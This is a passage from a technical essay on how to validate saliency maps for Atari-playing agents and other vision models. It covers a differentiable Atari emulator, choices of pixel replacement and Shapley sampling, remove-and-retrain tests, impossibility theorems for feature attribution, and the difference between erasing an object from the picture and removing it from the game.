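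A different design makes the cue the only useful source of information. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) tests a vision model on images 64 pixels square. The left half contains the angle the model must predict, and the right half varies independently of that angle, so the left half is the correct region "by construction". A model that predicts the angle accurately on new images must be using the left half. We can't infer as much from a hinted agent's score. But the construction determines only which information is useful. A trained model may still react to the right half by mistake, and a map that accurately showed this would be penalised.

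Planted cues are also easier to find than most of what matters in a game. Hint pixels stay in one place and have a meaning of their own, whereas a ball moves and its position matters only in relation to the paddle. Finding the hints is a useful minimum test, but a saliency method that passes it might still fail on the ball. The hints also don't determine how bright the map should be.

### An Atari console with gradients

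In 2026, researchers tried to provide a system that is both complicated and fully known by using the Atari 2600 itself. They rewrote the console as a program through which one can compute gradients, once in the programming language Julia and once in JAX, a Python library for machine learning. This allows gradient methods made for neural networks to run on the console, whose mechanism is known down to the individual instruction.

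To check their versions, the developers compared them with Xitari, the emulator that DeepMind released with its Atari agent DQN. On all 64 games, the 128 bytes of memory and all 210 × 160 pixels were identical in every frame they compared. After the start-up sequence, they compared the memory for 30 frames without any input and the pixels for 60 frames with a fixed series of joystick actions, which is at most one second of play per game. These matches are good evidence that the copies are exact, since timing errors in an emulator tend to show up quickly, but they don't prove that the copies will match Xitari for a whole game.

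The comparison also exposed a fault in Xitari. One game's demonstration mode uses uninitialised memory as a source of random numbers, and Xitari fills this memory using the computer's clock, even if the user has fixed the random seed. The same game therefore looks different on every run, and an experimenter who compared an altered run with an unaltered one would count this difference as part of the effect of the alteration.

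Digital hardware has no useful gradients of its own, so the developers rewrote its operations as formulas. To read memory cell $a$ from a list of cells $r$, for instance, they multiply every cell by 1 if it is the right one and by 0 otherwise, and add up the results:

$$\text{read}(r,a) = \sum_i [\,i = a\,]\, r_i = r_a$$

If the cells contain 7, 12, 3 and 9, reading the third gives 0 × 7 + 0 × 12 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 9 = 3. The result is the same as an ordinary read, but it has a gradient with respect to the contents. Raising the third number raises the output by the same amount, and changing the others has no effect on it.

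Branches are harder, because a program either jumps to another instruction or doesn't. Suppose it is at instruction 100 and will jump ahead by 10 if a signal $z$ is positive. The developers use a smooth version of this choice,

$$\text{soft} = 100 + 10\,\sigma(\alpha z), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how sharp the switch is. At $z = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, this gives 108.8, which isn't an instruction the program should go to. They correct it with a technique called a straight-through estimator:

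$$\text{value} = \text{soft} + \text{sg}(\text{hard} - \text{soft})$$

"Hard" is the true destination, 110. The function sg, for stop-gradient, leaves a number unchanged but makes the computer treat it as a constant when calculating gradients. The value is therefore 108.8 + 1.2 = 110, as in the real console, while the gradient is about 2.1, from the smooth formula, instead of the zero gradient of the real jump at this point.

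The developers prove that these changes never affect what the game does. Every operation returns the same number as the original, so two runs that agree before a step of the program also agree after it. Rounding introduces no errors because the console uses only whole numbers small enough for the computer to store exactly. The proof shows that the differentiable mode matches the developers' own ordinary mode, but the evidence that it matches Xitari comes from the one-second tests.

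They also ran Space Invaders without the straight-through correction, so the console used rounded soft values. In this mode, the cells next to the right one also contribute slightly to each memory read, with weights that shrink as a setting called the temperature falls. At a temperature of 0.14, the neighbours can shift a value by at most about 0.40, so rounding restores the right number, and all 3,000 instructions they checked were correct. At 0.20, the second instruction was already different. With settings just outside the safe range, the game stayed recognisable but lost a column of invaders, so gradients from such a run would be those of a slightly different game.

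With the correction, the run is exact but the gradient is a surrogate, the slope of a formula the developers chose to replace the original. Its size depends on that choice. In a test with one of the invaders, the picture was identical at every setting, but the strongest gradient at $\alpha = 2$ was 53% of the strongest at $\alpha = 6$, and at $\alpha = 20$ it was 15%. So the console provides a known mechanism to check gradients against, but not a true gradient that a saliency method should reproduce.

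### The joystick that seems to do nothing

In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right. The developers ran the original game to a scene 35 seconds after start-up and calculated the gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick. The straightforward calculation gave exactly zero at every pixel, so a saliency map made from it would be blank, as if the joystick had no effect on the screen.

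The reason is that the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, the column where it starts drawing. Take a simplified version in which the joystick signal $u$ goes from 0 to 1 and the column is

$$c(u) = 50 + \lfloor u \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Between 0 and 1 the column stays at 50 and the slope is zero. At 1 it jumps to 51, and a gradient doesn't register jumps. The cannon has moved by one column, but every slope along the way was zero.

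This is worse than the saturated unit in the first answer, whose output was flat at the input but sloped nearer the baseline. Integrated gradients gave the right attribution there, but here every slope it sums would be zero.

To restore a gradient, the developers allow the cannon to sit between columns. If $s_k$ is the brightness of the cannon's $k$-th column, counting from zero, the brightness of screen column $j$ becomes

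$$x_j = \sum_k s_k \max\big(0,\; 1 - |\,j - c - k\,|\big).$$

For any whole number $c$, this draws the original picture. Suppose the cannon is three columns wide, with brightness 1, and moves from $c = 50$ to $c = 50.1$. Column 50 fades to 0.9, column 53 rises to 0.1, and columns 51 and 52 don't change. The gradient is therefore negative on the edge the cannon is leaving, positive on the edge it is moving into, and zero in between.

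The developers found this pattern in the real game, where all of the gradient was on the cannon's edges. They also calculated the reverse, how each joystick direction contributes to moving the cannon right. The result was +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down, while the naive gradient was again zero. The known wiring confirms which directions matter and their signs, but 35.7 is a slope, not a measured distance.

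An input can have an effect even when its gradient is zero. Someone can see this without a differentiable console by holding the joystick to the right in an ordinary emulator for a few frames, running the same frames without touching it, and comparing the screens. We know from this intervention that the blank map is wrong. Knowledge of the mechanism explained why the gradient failed and showed where to repair it, but with an unfamiliar network nobody would know where to make the repair.

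Most game-playing networks are built from functions that have slopes, so their logits rarely have a gradient of zero everywhere. But an agent that always picks the top-ranked action makes the same kind of jump as the cannon. Its choice stays the same under tiny changes to the pixels, then switches to another move, so the gradient of the choice is zero for every pixel, including the ball's. Gradient maps avoid this problem by using the gradient of the logits or values instead.

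The choice of output can also hide an effect when every function is smooth. Suppose a network reports an angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), and a saliency method adds the two numbers before taking the gradient. The slope of the sum is cos θ − sin θ, which is zero at 45 degrees even though both numbers are changing. In a four-number version of this problem, *Attribution Through the Decoder* reports a score of 0.495 against the known region for the 52 of 2,000 images closest to points where the slope of the sum is zero. A method that follows the directions in which the output can change still scored near 1. Because the images were constructed with a known region, the test exposed a failure that might have looked like a finding on ordinary photographs.

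### From the console to the agent

The console's developers describe the joystick example as a proof of concept and don't claim to have tested saliency methods. They leave scoring the methods and extending the work to trained agents for later.

That extension is a large step. Suppose $u$ is the height of the ball in the console's memory, $x_p$ the brightness of pixel $p$ and $z_a$ an agent's logit for action $a$. Leaving aside the shrinking and cropping of the picture, the gradient from the ball's height to the logit is

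$$\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial u} = \sum_p \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_p}\,\frac{\partial x_p}{\partial u}.$$

The console supplies the second factor, how the pixels depend on the ball. The first factor comes from the network, and knowing how the console works doesn't make that factor more trustworthy. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle received the same kind of picture as an agent that follows the ball would have, so complete knowledge of how the game draws the paddle and the ball wouldn't have revealed which one the agents used.

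To know the whole mechanism, someone would have to build the policy as well. The readable decision trees that Delfosse and colleagues trained are only a partial example, because they don't take pixels as input and so can't show what a saliency map of the screen should look like. One could set a network's weights by hand so that it computes the ball's height from the pixels and ignores everything else. Replacing an ignored pixel with any value would then have exactly zero effect, which is a stronger guarantee than testing a sample of replacements can give. One objection is that trained networks are messier than anything a person would design, so a method could pass on the hand-built network and fail on real agents.

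Other recent software makes the interventions in the second answer easier but does not supply a known policy. *JAXtari* (2026), which also uses JAX but is separate from the differentiable console, rewrites the logic of Atari-style games to run quickly on graphics processors. Researchers can change a game's rules or appearance in its source code and test a trained agent on the result, instead of searching the console's memory for the right byte.

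An alternative to knowing the mechanism is to run every intervention of interest. *FlyHack* (2026) does this for a vision model whose wiring follows a map of biological nerve connections. The ground truth is the measured effect of replacing each connection, one at a time, so nobody needs to know what a connection is for.

The paper then scores attribution methods against these effects. One of them, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a connection's signal. When the actual intervention replaced the signal with its average, estimates that assumed the same replacement had an average rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. Estimates that assumed the signal was set to zero had an average correlation of only 0.126. Among the connections with the largest effects, the correlations were 0.783 and 0.132. Both versions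 were good at identifying the most important connections, but their estimated effect sizes were meaningful only for the replacement they assumed.

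## What should replace a removed pixel, and how many should be removed at once

In *FlyHack*, estimates of a connection's effect were accurate only if they assumed the same replacement that the experiment used. Saliency maps have the same problem. "This pixel matters" can mean that the network's output changes when the pixel turns black, or that it changes when the pixel takes its value from another frame, and a network may respond to one change and not the other. It can also refer to removing the pixel alone or together with its neighbours. Measuring how altered pixels affect the output therefore gives a single ground truth only after someone has chosen a replacement and decided how many pixels to remove at once.

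### Six replacements for the ball in Pong

Pong has a nearly white ball on a brown background, which becomes fairly dark grey in greyscale. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), let the background be 0.3 and the ball 0.9. Suppose part of a network measures how much a patch stands out and outputs $|p - 0.3|$ for a patch of brightness $p$. It outputs 0.6 for the ball and 0 for an empty patch. The table gives the original output minus the output after the replacement.

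| Replacement | Effect of replacing the ball | Effect of replacing an empty patch |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Medium grey (0.5) | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Blur (suppose the ball fades to 0.6) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Background colour (0.3) | 0.6 | 0 |
| The same patch from a random other frame | About 0.6 | About 0 |
| A sample that fits the rest of the frame | About 0 | About 0 |

A black square on Pong's background stands out half as much as the ball does. Black paint therefore hides half of the ball's effect and creates an effect in every empty patch. If a map shows only the size of each effect, the ball will appear exactly as bright on it as the empty court. Breakout's background is already black, so the same paint erases the ball completely. Grey paint has the same problem as black, but milder.

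Blur leaves empty areas unchanged, but it only dims the ball, so a network that uses the ball's approximate position may still detect it. Blurring the middle of a large, evenly coloured block changes nothing, so blur can hide the effect of large objects.

Replacing the ball's pixels with the background colour works well here because we know what is behind the ball. But someone has to decide where an object ends, and a maze wall or the background itself has nothing behind it to use as a replacement.

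Patches from other frames avoid that decision. In Pong they nearly always show empty court, though occasionally one adds a second ball. Their main weakness is that they hide the effect of anything that never changes. If a maze wall looks the same in every frame, its replacement is identical to the original and its measured effect is exactly zero, even if the agent depends on the wall. Janzing and colleagues defend a similar result, arguing that an input at its average value contributes nothing to the output's deviation from its average. That is reasonable if the map is meant to explain why this frame's output is unusual, but not if it is meant to show everything the network relies on.

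Replacing the patch that contains the ball with a sample that fits the rest of the frame has no measured effect, even though this seems like the most careful choice. During a rally there is always one ball on the screen, so if the visible part of the frame doesn't contain it, a good sample puts it back in the hidden patch.

### Off-distribution inputs

Training doesn't directly constrain how a network responds to pictures unlike those it was trained on, such as a Pong court with a black square in it. If the output changes when someone paints over the ball, the cause may be the missing ball or the unfamiliar square. The Breakout agent that hardly scored once its paddle and ball turned red shows how much an unfamiliar color can hurt performance. A simple control is to paint the same square over several empty patches. If the output changes about as much there, the change from covering the ball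 is weak evidence that the network relies on the ball.

The choice of replacement doesn't always affect how faithful an explanation is. On two physics problems, *OperatorSHAP* (2026) finds no meaningful difference between filling in zeros and filling in each sample's average. It still recommends reporting the replacement along with the map, because different replacements answer different questions.

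### Should a sample fit the pixels that remain?

There are two ways to sample missing values. Marginal sampling draws them from their usual distribution regardless of the remaining inputs, for example by pasting in a patch from a random frame. Conditional sampling draws only values that are consistent with the remaining inputs. Researchers disagree about which is right, mostly in work on Shapley values.

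Janzing and colleagues' earlier example of two identical inputs shows where the two methods differ. $X_1$ is a fair coin flip, $X_2$ is a copy of it, and the network computes $f(X_1, X_2) = X_1$. When both inputs are 1, the average output depends on which inputs we keep.

| Inputs kept | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
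| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of $X_1$** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Shapley value of $X_2$** | 0 | 0.25 |

The two columns differ only when we keep $X_2$ and hide $X_1$. Marginal sampling then replaces $X_1$ with a new coin toss, while conditional sampling copies the 1 from $X_2$. With marginal sampling, $X_1$ therefore gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. With conditional sampling, the second term is ½(1 − 1) = 0, because $X_2$ already determines $X_1$. $X_1$ then gets only 0.25, and $X_2$ gets the other 0.25 although the network never uses $X_2$. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent, which neighbouring pixels almost never are.

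In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) also object to giving credit to unused inputs. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but conditional sampling also gave credit to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data makes every measured value unique to one patient. Any one measurement then identifies the patient, so all ten get equal credit, regardless of how the model uses them. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest replacing missing inputs with values from a single chosen baseline, which always gives unused inputs zero credit.

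Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional sampling instead. Their main objection to marginal sampling is that it combines parts of unrelated examples, which gives the network pictures unlike any in its training data. They also point out that a network's formula can be misleading. In the coin example, a second network that computes $X_2$ would give the same output as the first on every input that occurs. Conditional sampling explains both networks in the same way, but marginal sampling gives all the credit to $X_1$ for the first and to $X_2$ for the second.

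They think this could be used to hide discrimination. To show how, they trained a network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, with a penalty for changing its output when someone's recorded sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. With marginal sampling, sex got no credit for the new network's predictions, but with conditional sampling, the explanations for the two networks were similar.

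I think both explanations are right, but about different things. The new network hardly responds to the entry for sex, so zero is the correct answer if we want to know which inputs it uses. Its predictions can still correlate closely with sex because other entries carry the same information, and someone checking for discrimination would want to know that.

Frye and colleagues also tested both sampling methods on data where the correct explanation was known. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A program called an isolation forest learned to pick out these unusual points without error. An explanation counted as correct if it gave the first five features the most credit. With marginal sampling, a quarter of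 the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional sampling produced far fewer wrong explanations.

This is good evidence that splicing can distort an explanation, especially since the program treated many of the spliced points as outliers. It's less clear that the chosen answer describes the program correctly. A point is unusual because five features disagree with the other fifteen, and a program could detect the disagreement from either group. As with the hint pixels, we know how the data were made but not how the trained system uses them.

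*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that multiplies the model's output by the probability of the input, so that very unlikely combinations have little effect. An unused feature can then still get credit if it affects that probability, and the scores no longer measure changes in the output alone. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops methods for conditional sampling but describes the choice between conditional and marginal sampling as "not a settled matter", and notes that widely used software such as TreeSHAP now defaults to marginal sampling. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found a third version, which draws each missing value separately, the clearest. That version produces even more impossible combinations, and with pixels it would fill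 the removed area with something like television static.

Marginal sampling seems the better choice for a saliency map meant to show which pixels a network uses. For the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle, conditional sampling would assign some importance to the ball even if an agent ignored it completely, and the map would fail to reveal the shortcut that a researcher would want to find. Marginal sampling would separate the effects of the two objects, but it would also show the agent positions that it rarely sees.

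### Removing one pixel or several

Suppose a network computes $f(a,b) = \max(a,b)$, both inputs are 1, and we remove an input by setting it to 0. Removing either input alone changes nothing because the other is still 1, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. If we test the inputs one at a time, we will conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the whole output.

Shapley values avoid this mistake. An input adds 1 if it comes first in the ordering and 0 if it comes second, so each input gets 0.5. But they introduce a different ambiguity, because each input would also get 0.5 in a network that computes the minimum.

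| Network | Effect of removing $a$ | Effect of removing $b$ | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$: either input is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\min(a,b)$: both inputs are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values alone don't show whether the inputs are interchangeable or both necessary. Removing one input at a time distinguishes the two cases, but the individual effects don't add up to the effect of removing both inputs together in either case.

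An Atari agent's input contains this kind of redundancy whenever an object stays still, because the object appears in the same place in all four stacked frames. Suppose a network outputs 1 if the object is visible in at least one frame. Erasing it from up to three frames does not change the output, but erasing it from all four lowers the output by 1. A map made by testing each input number separately would therefore give the object zero saliency, even though each of the four copies has a Shapley value of 0.25.

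Erasing every copy of an object isn't always the right choice, because it can hide an effect that erasing one copy reveals. A network might detect movement by subtracting the previous frame from the newest one, which gives zero for an object at rest. If we erase the object from the newest frame only, it will seem to have moved, and the output will change. If we erase it from all four frames, the output stays at zero. However, the effect of erasing one copy in this example comes from a movement that the experimenter created.

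A moving object causes another problem because it is in a different place in each of the four frames. To make their maps, Huber and colleagues apparently altered the same position in all four. If a ball moves by more than its own width between frames, a patch at one position covers it in only one frame. To remove the ball completely, the experimenter has to move the patch with it from frame to frame.

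We can also score groups of pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that group scores can represent some very simple functions that scores for individual features can't, even when there is only one group of correlated features. For the maximum of two inputs, the pair would get a group score of 1, which matches the effect of removing both. We still have to choose the groups, and a game's objects are a natural choice only if the network responds to whole objects.

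### Removing pixels and retraining the network

Image classification researchers have tried to avoid off-distribution inputs by training a new network on the altered pictures. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the best-known test of this kind, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It ranks the pixels of each picture by their brightness in a saliency map, replaces the highest-ranked ones throughout the dataset, and trains a new classifier on the result. If the new classifier is much less accurate than the original, the map has probably found useful pixels.

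The new classifier has seen the replacement throughout training, so it is no longer unfamiliar. But *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of new models, so it reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about the model being explained. A map can correctly show that the original network used pixel $a$ and still fail the test because the new network learns to use pixel $b$. The paper that introduced ROAR acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are removed.

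Pictures can contain a lot of redundant information. When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, accuracy for three of the methods, including integrated gradients, didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. The methods that did better had smoother maps, and smoothing another method's map improved its result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR favours blurry maps. This is probably because a smooth map removes whole regions, while a speckled one leaves neighbouring pixels that carry much the same information. Part of a method's score would then depend on how its map groups the pixels and not on whether it identified the right ones.

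Beechey and colleagues objected that a retrained agent might act very differently from the original, so retraining would be even less suitable for game-playing agents.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, explain that later researchers showed fixed replacement values can distort such tests. This motivated ROAD, a successor to ROAR whose replacements are meant to stay closer to the training data. ROAD addresses one weakness of ROAR, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the same bias towards blurry maps in it.

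### One breast scan classifier, four ways to remove a patch

A September 2026 study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much the choice of replacement can affect a saliency method's score when the model stays the same. They trained a vision transformer, a network that divides images into patches, to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They then removed patches from 116 test scans in steps of 5%, starting with those a saliency map marked as most important, and recorded the model's confidence. If the map is right, confidence should fall quickly, so a lower average confidence is better.

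They removed patches in four ways. The first two replaced each patch with "black" or "white", set ten standard deviations below and above the average intensity, beyond anything in the test scans. The third used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer leave the patch out of its calculations, so it needs no replacement value. The table shows the results for four of the methods they tested and for removing patches in random order.

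| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beats random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random order by 0.176 and HiResCAM beats it by 0.095. Someone who tested only black patches could conclude that all of these saliency maps are worthless. The black-patch scores are all close to one third, which is roughly what a model with three classes would average if its output did not depend on the scan. This fits Poolpol and colleagues' explanation that extreme values disrupt the model's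 predictions regardless of which patches they cover.

They also conclude that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their numbers support this less well. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM swap first place, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, and the order of the other two methods in the table never changes. The gap between the methods and random does change a great deal. The darkest value in the scan separates them nearly as well as attention masking does, so a fixed colour isn't necessarily a problem if the model has seen it before.

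The study used a single model, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Attention masking also can't be used with the convolutional networks in most Atari agents, because they need an input value for every pixel.

### Agreement and validity

A definition from August 2026 makes the choice of intervention part of what it means for an explanation to be faithful. It comes from the company Guide Labs, where Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a language model that they trained to be explainable. They call an explanation faithful only with respect to a particular model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. It has to meet two conditions:

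- **Agreement:** the explanation's scores predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training included the altered inputs that these interventions produce, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

The measured change in the output, $\Delta$, agrees with the change the scores predict, $\hat\Delta$, if $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$.

Whether a saliency map is faithful can depend on which family of removals we test. For example, suppose a network outputs the maximum of two inputs, and removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. If we predict the effect of a joint removal by adding the scores of the removed inputs, scores of 0 and 0 are exact for the single removals but off by 1 for the joint removal. The Shapley values, 0.5 and 0.5, are exact for the joint removal but off by 0.5 for each single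 one. No pair of scores is exact for all three removals, because the single removals require two zeros, which can't add up to 1. Giving each input a score of 1/3 minimizes the largest error, which is then 1/3.

The validity condition rules out a lot of current practice. An ordinary Atari agent never encounters black squares during training, so under this definition even a perfect map of their effects would be unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by hiding parts of the input throughout training, so their model has been trained on inputs with missing words. Training an Atari agent this way would again produce a new agent, and the map would explain that agent instead of the original.

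Requiring validity seems too strict when the claim is only that the output changes when certain pixels turn black, because the measurement is enough to establish that. The requirement becomes necessary when someone uses the measurement to claim that the agent needs the ball. Even then, training on altered pictures makes them familiar to the network but doesn't ensure that it treats a black square as missing information. It could learn to treat the square as an object.

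### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The agreement condition covers only interventions in the stated family. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, it is unsafe to conclude from a high score that the output will rise if the feature increases a little, or from a score of zero that the feature has no effect. People often draw both conclusions.

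The theorems concern methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

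A single pixel is enough to show the problem. Let its brightness $p$ be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and let its current value be 0.5. Consider three networks:

$$f_1(p) = p, \qquad f_2(p) = 1 - p, \qquad f_3(p) = 0.5$$

All three currently output 0.5, which is also their average output over all possible values. A complete method must therefore give the pixel a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in every case. But making the pixel brighter raises the output of the first network, lowers that of the second and doesn't affect the third. The score is the same because it compares the current output with the average, which doesn't show whether the output rises or falls near 0.5.

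Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any score and any local behaviour if the baseline includes values outside the local range and the class of models is rich enough, as the class of ordinary neural networks is. In the worst case, someone who uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about how a model responds to small changes in a feature does no better than guessing, because their rate of correct detections can't exceed their rate of false alarms.

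This result is about the whole class of models, and the scores might be more reliable for the networks that people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted how the output would change. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients, could do better on tabular data, but every method they tried was close to random on images. For images, the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, as a per-pixel saliency map does.

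The theorems don't show that the scores fail to measure what they are defined to measure. They also don't apply to methods that lack one of the two properties. Plain gradients, for example, reliably detect whether a sufficiently small change in a feature has an effect. The theorems don't rule out testing the network directly, either. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing this by deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model on many altered inputs. To find out whether a Pong agent's output changes when the ball is slightly higher, an experimenter should draw the ball slightly higher and run the network again. Measuring the effect of painting the ball black, however accurately, doesn't answer that question.

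## When erasing an object from the picture and removing it from the game give opposite results

If an experimenter could erase an object so cleanly that the result looked exactly like a normal frame without it, that would solve the replacement problem. But erasing the object from the picture and removing it from the game could still have opposite effects on the return.

In a constructed example, an agent moves along a path where an enemy may be standing. It jumps if it sees an enemy and otherwise walks. It loses 10 points for walking into an enemy, 1 point for jumping (even if there is nothing to jump over), and none for walking along a free path. The enemy can be in the game or not, and in the picture or not, which gives four cases.

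| | Enemy in the picture | No enemy in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Enemy in the game** | Agent jumps, return −1 (normal play) | Agent walks into the enemy, return −10 |
| **No enemy in the game** | Agent jumps over nothing, return −1 | Agent walks freely, return 0 |

Erasing the enemy only from the picture lowers the agent's return by 9. Removing it from the game, as in the state interventions of Atrey and colleagues, raises the return by 1 because the agent no longer needs to jump.

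In both cases the network receives the same picture of an empty path and gives the same output. Any saliency score that compares the outputs for the original and altered pictures is therefore the same, whether it uses logits, probabilities or values. No map of the network's output can show whether a change will make the agent lose 9 points or gain 1.

### Effects through the rules and through sight

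The enemy affects the return by hurting any agent that walks into it and by changing the picture, which can change what the agent does. Two agents that ignore the picture help separate these effects. The table shows each agent's return, with the change from normal play in brackets.

| Agent | Normal play | Enemy erased from the picture | Enemy removed from the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps if it sees an enemy | −1 | −10 (−9) | 0 (+1) |
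| Always walks | −10 | −10 (0) | 0 (+10) |
| Always jumps | −1 | −1 (0) | −1 (0) |

Removing the enemy from the game has the largest effect on the agent that always walks, even though its actions don't depend on the picture. Erasing the enemy from the picture affects only the agent that uses it.

Mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, here the picture. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the natural direct effect as the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the intermediate variable keeps its earlier value. The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the cause stays the same but the intermediate variable takes the value it would have had if the cause had changed.

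Let $Y(g,p)$ be the return, where $g$ is 1 if the enemy is in the game, $p$ is 1 if it is in the picture, and both are otherwise 0. The total effect of the enemy's presence is then

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \underbrace{[\,Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\,]}_{\text{rules: } -10} + \underbrace{[\,Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)\,]}_{\text{sight: } +9} = -1.$$

The enemy makes the agent lose 10 points if the agent can't see it, and seeing it reduces that loss by 9 points. Something the game only displays, such as the score in Amidar, has no effect through the rules.

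A claim that the agent uses certain pixels is about the indirect effect, which is the effect through sight. Discrimination lawsuits, one of Pearl's examples, are about the direct effect. The court wants to know whether the employer would have made the same decision if the applicant had been of a different sex but had the same qualifications.

The split isn't unique, however. We can also write the total effect as

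$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \underbrace{[\,Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\,]}_{\text{rules: } 0} + \underbrace{[\,Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\,]}_{\text{sight: } -1} = -1.$$

In this version, the effect through the rules is zero because the agent jumps either way. Seeing the enemy lowers the score by one point because the agent jumps when it doesn't need to. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) defines a separate indirect effect for each level of the cause. Here, the indirect effect is +9 with the enemy in the game and −1 without it.

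The two values differ because seeing an enemy helps only if there is an enemy to avoid. In a similar example from Pearl, a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when taking the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect, because the patient takes no aspirin without it, but it has an effect if the doctor prescribes aspirin with or without the drug.

The right number for explaining a frame in which the enemy is in the game is +9, because it comes from changing only what the agent sees and leaving the game as it was. The −1 is the loss from a false alarm. Pearl gives business examples of both kinds of question. A firm may want to know how well a decision would work if it hid the decision from a competitor, or what it would gain by bluffing the competitor into believing it had made the decision. Hiding the decision corresponds to an invisible enemy,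 and bluffing corresponds to a phantom one.

### Altered observations in an unaltered game

Researchers who study attacks on agents have a formal model of picture-only changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call it a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The true state is $s$, but the agent sees $\nu(s)$, where $\nu$ is a fixed rule for altering what it sees. The expected return is then

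$$\tilde V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability of each next state and $R$ is the reward. The altered observation $\nu(s)$ appears only in the policy, while the next state and reward depend on the true state. In the example, $s$ is a path with an enemy and $\nu(s)$ is an empty path, so the agent walks and loses 10 points. If the experimenter removes the enemy from the game, $s$ itself is an empty path and the agent can walk without losing points.

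Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed policy and a fixed alteration of the picture can "merge" into a single policy. Erasing the enemy from every picture is equivalent to replacing the agent with one that always walks, in the same game with the same points available. They contrast this with robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the true state but the environment changes.

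The opposite results also explain why an attacker shouldn't choose the altered picture with the lowest value estimate. That estimate is what the agent could expect if the picture were true, but the attacker needs the value of the resulting action in the real state. Saliency maps of the value output have the same problem. If the network's estimates are accurate, erasing the enemy raises the value estimate from −1 to 0. This increase correctly predicts the effect of removing the enemy from the game, but it has the wrong sign for the effect of hiding it.

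With accurate action values, we can predict the effect of hiding the enemy for one decision. We find the action the agent chooses on the altered picture, then look up its value on the original. Here the agent chooses to walk. With the enemy visible, walking has a value of −10 and jumping has a value of −1, which gives the correct difference of −9. The formula determines which intervention the score describes, and the prediction is only as accurate as the network's value estimates.

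Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much altering the observation can lower the return. For any state, the loss is at most

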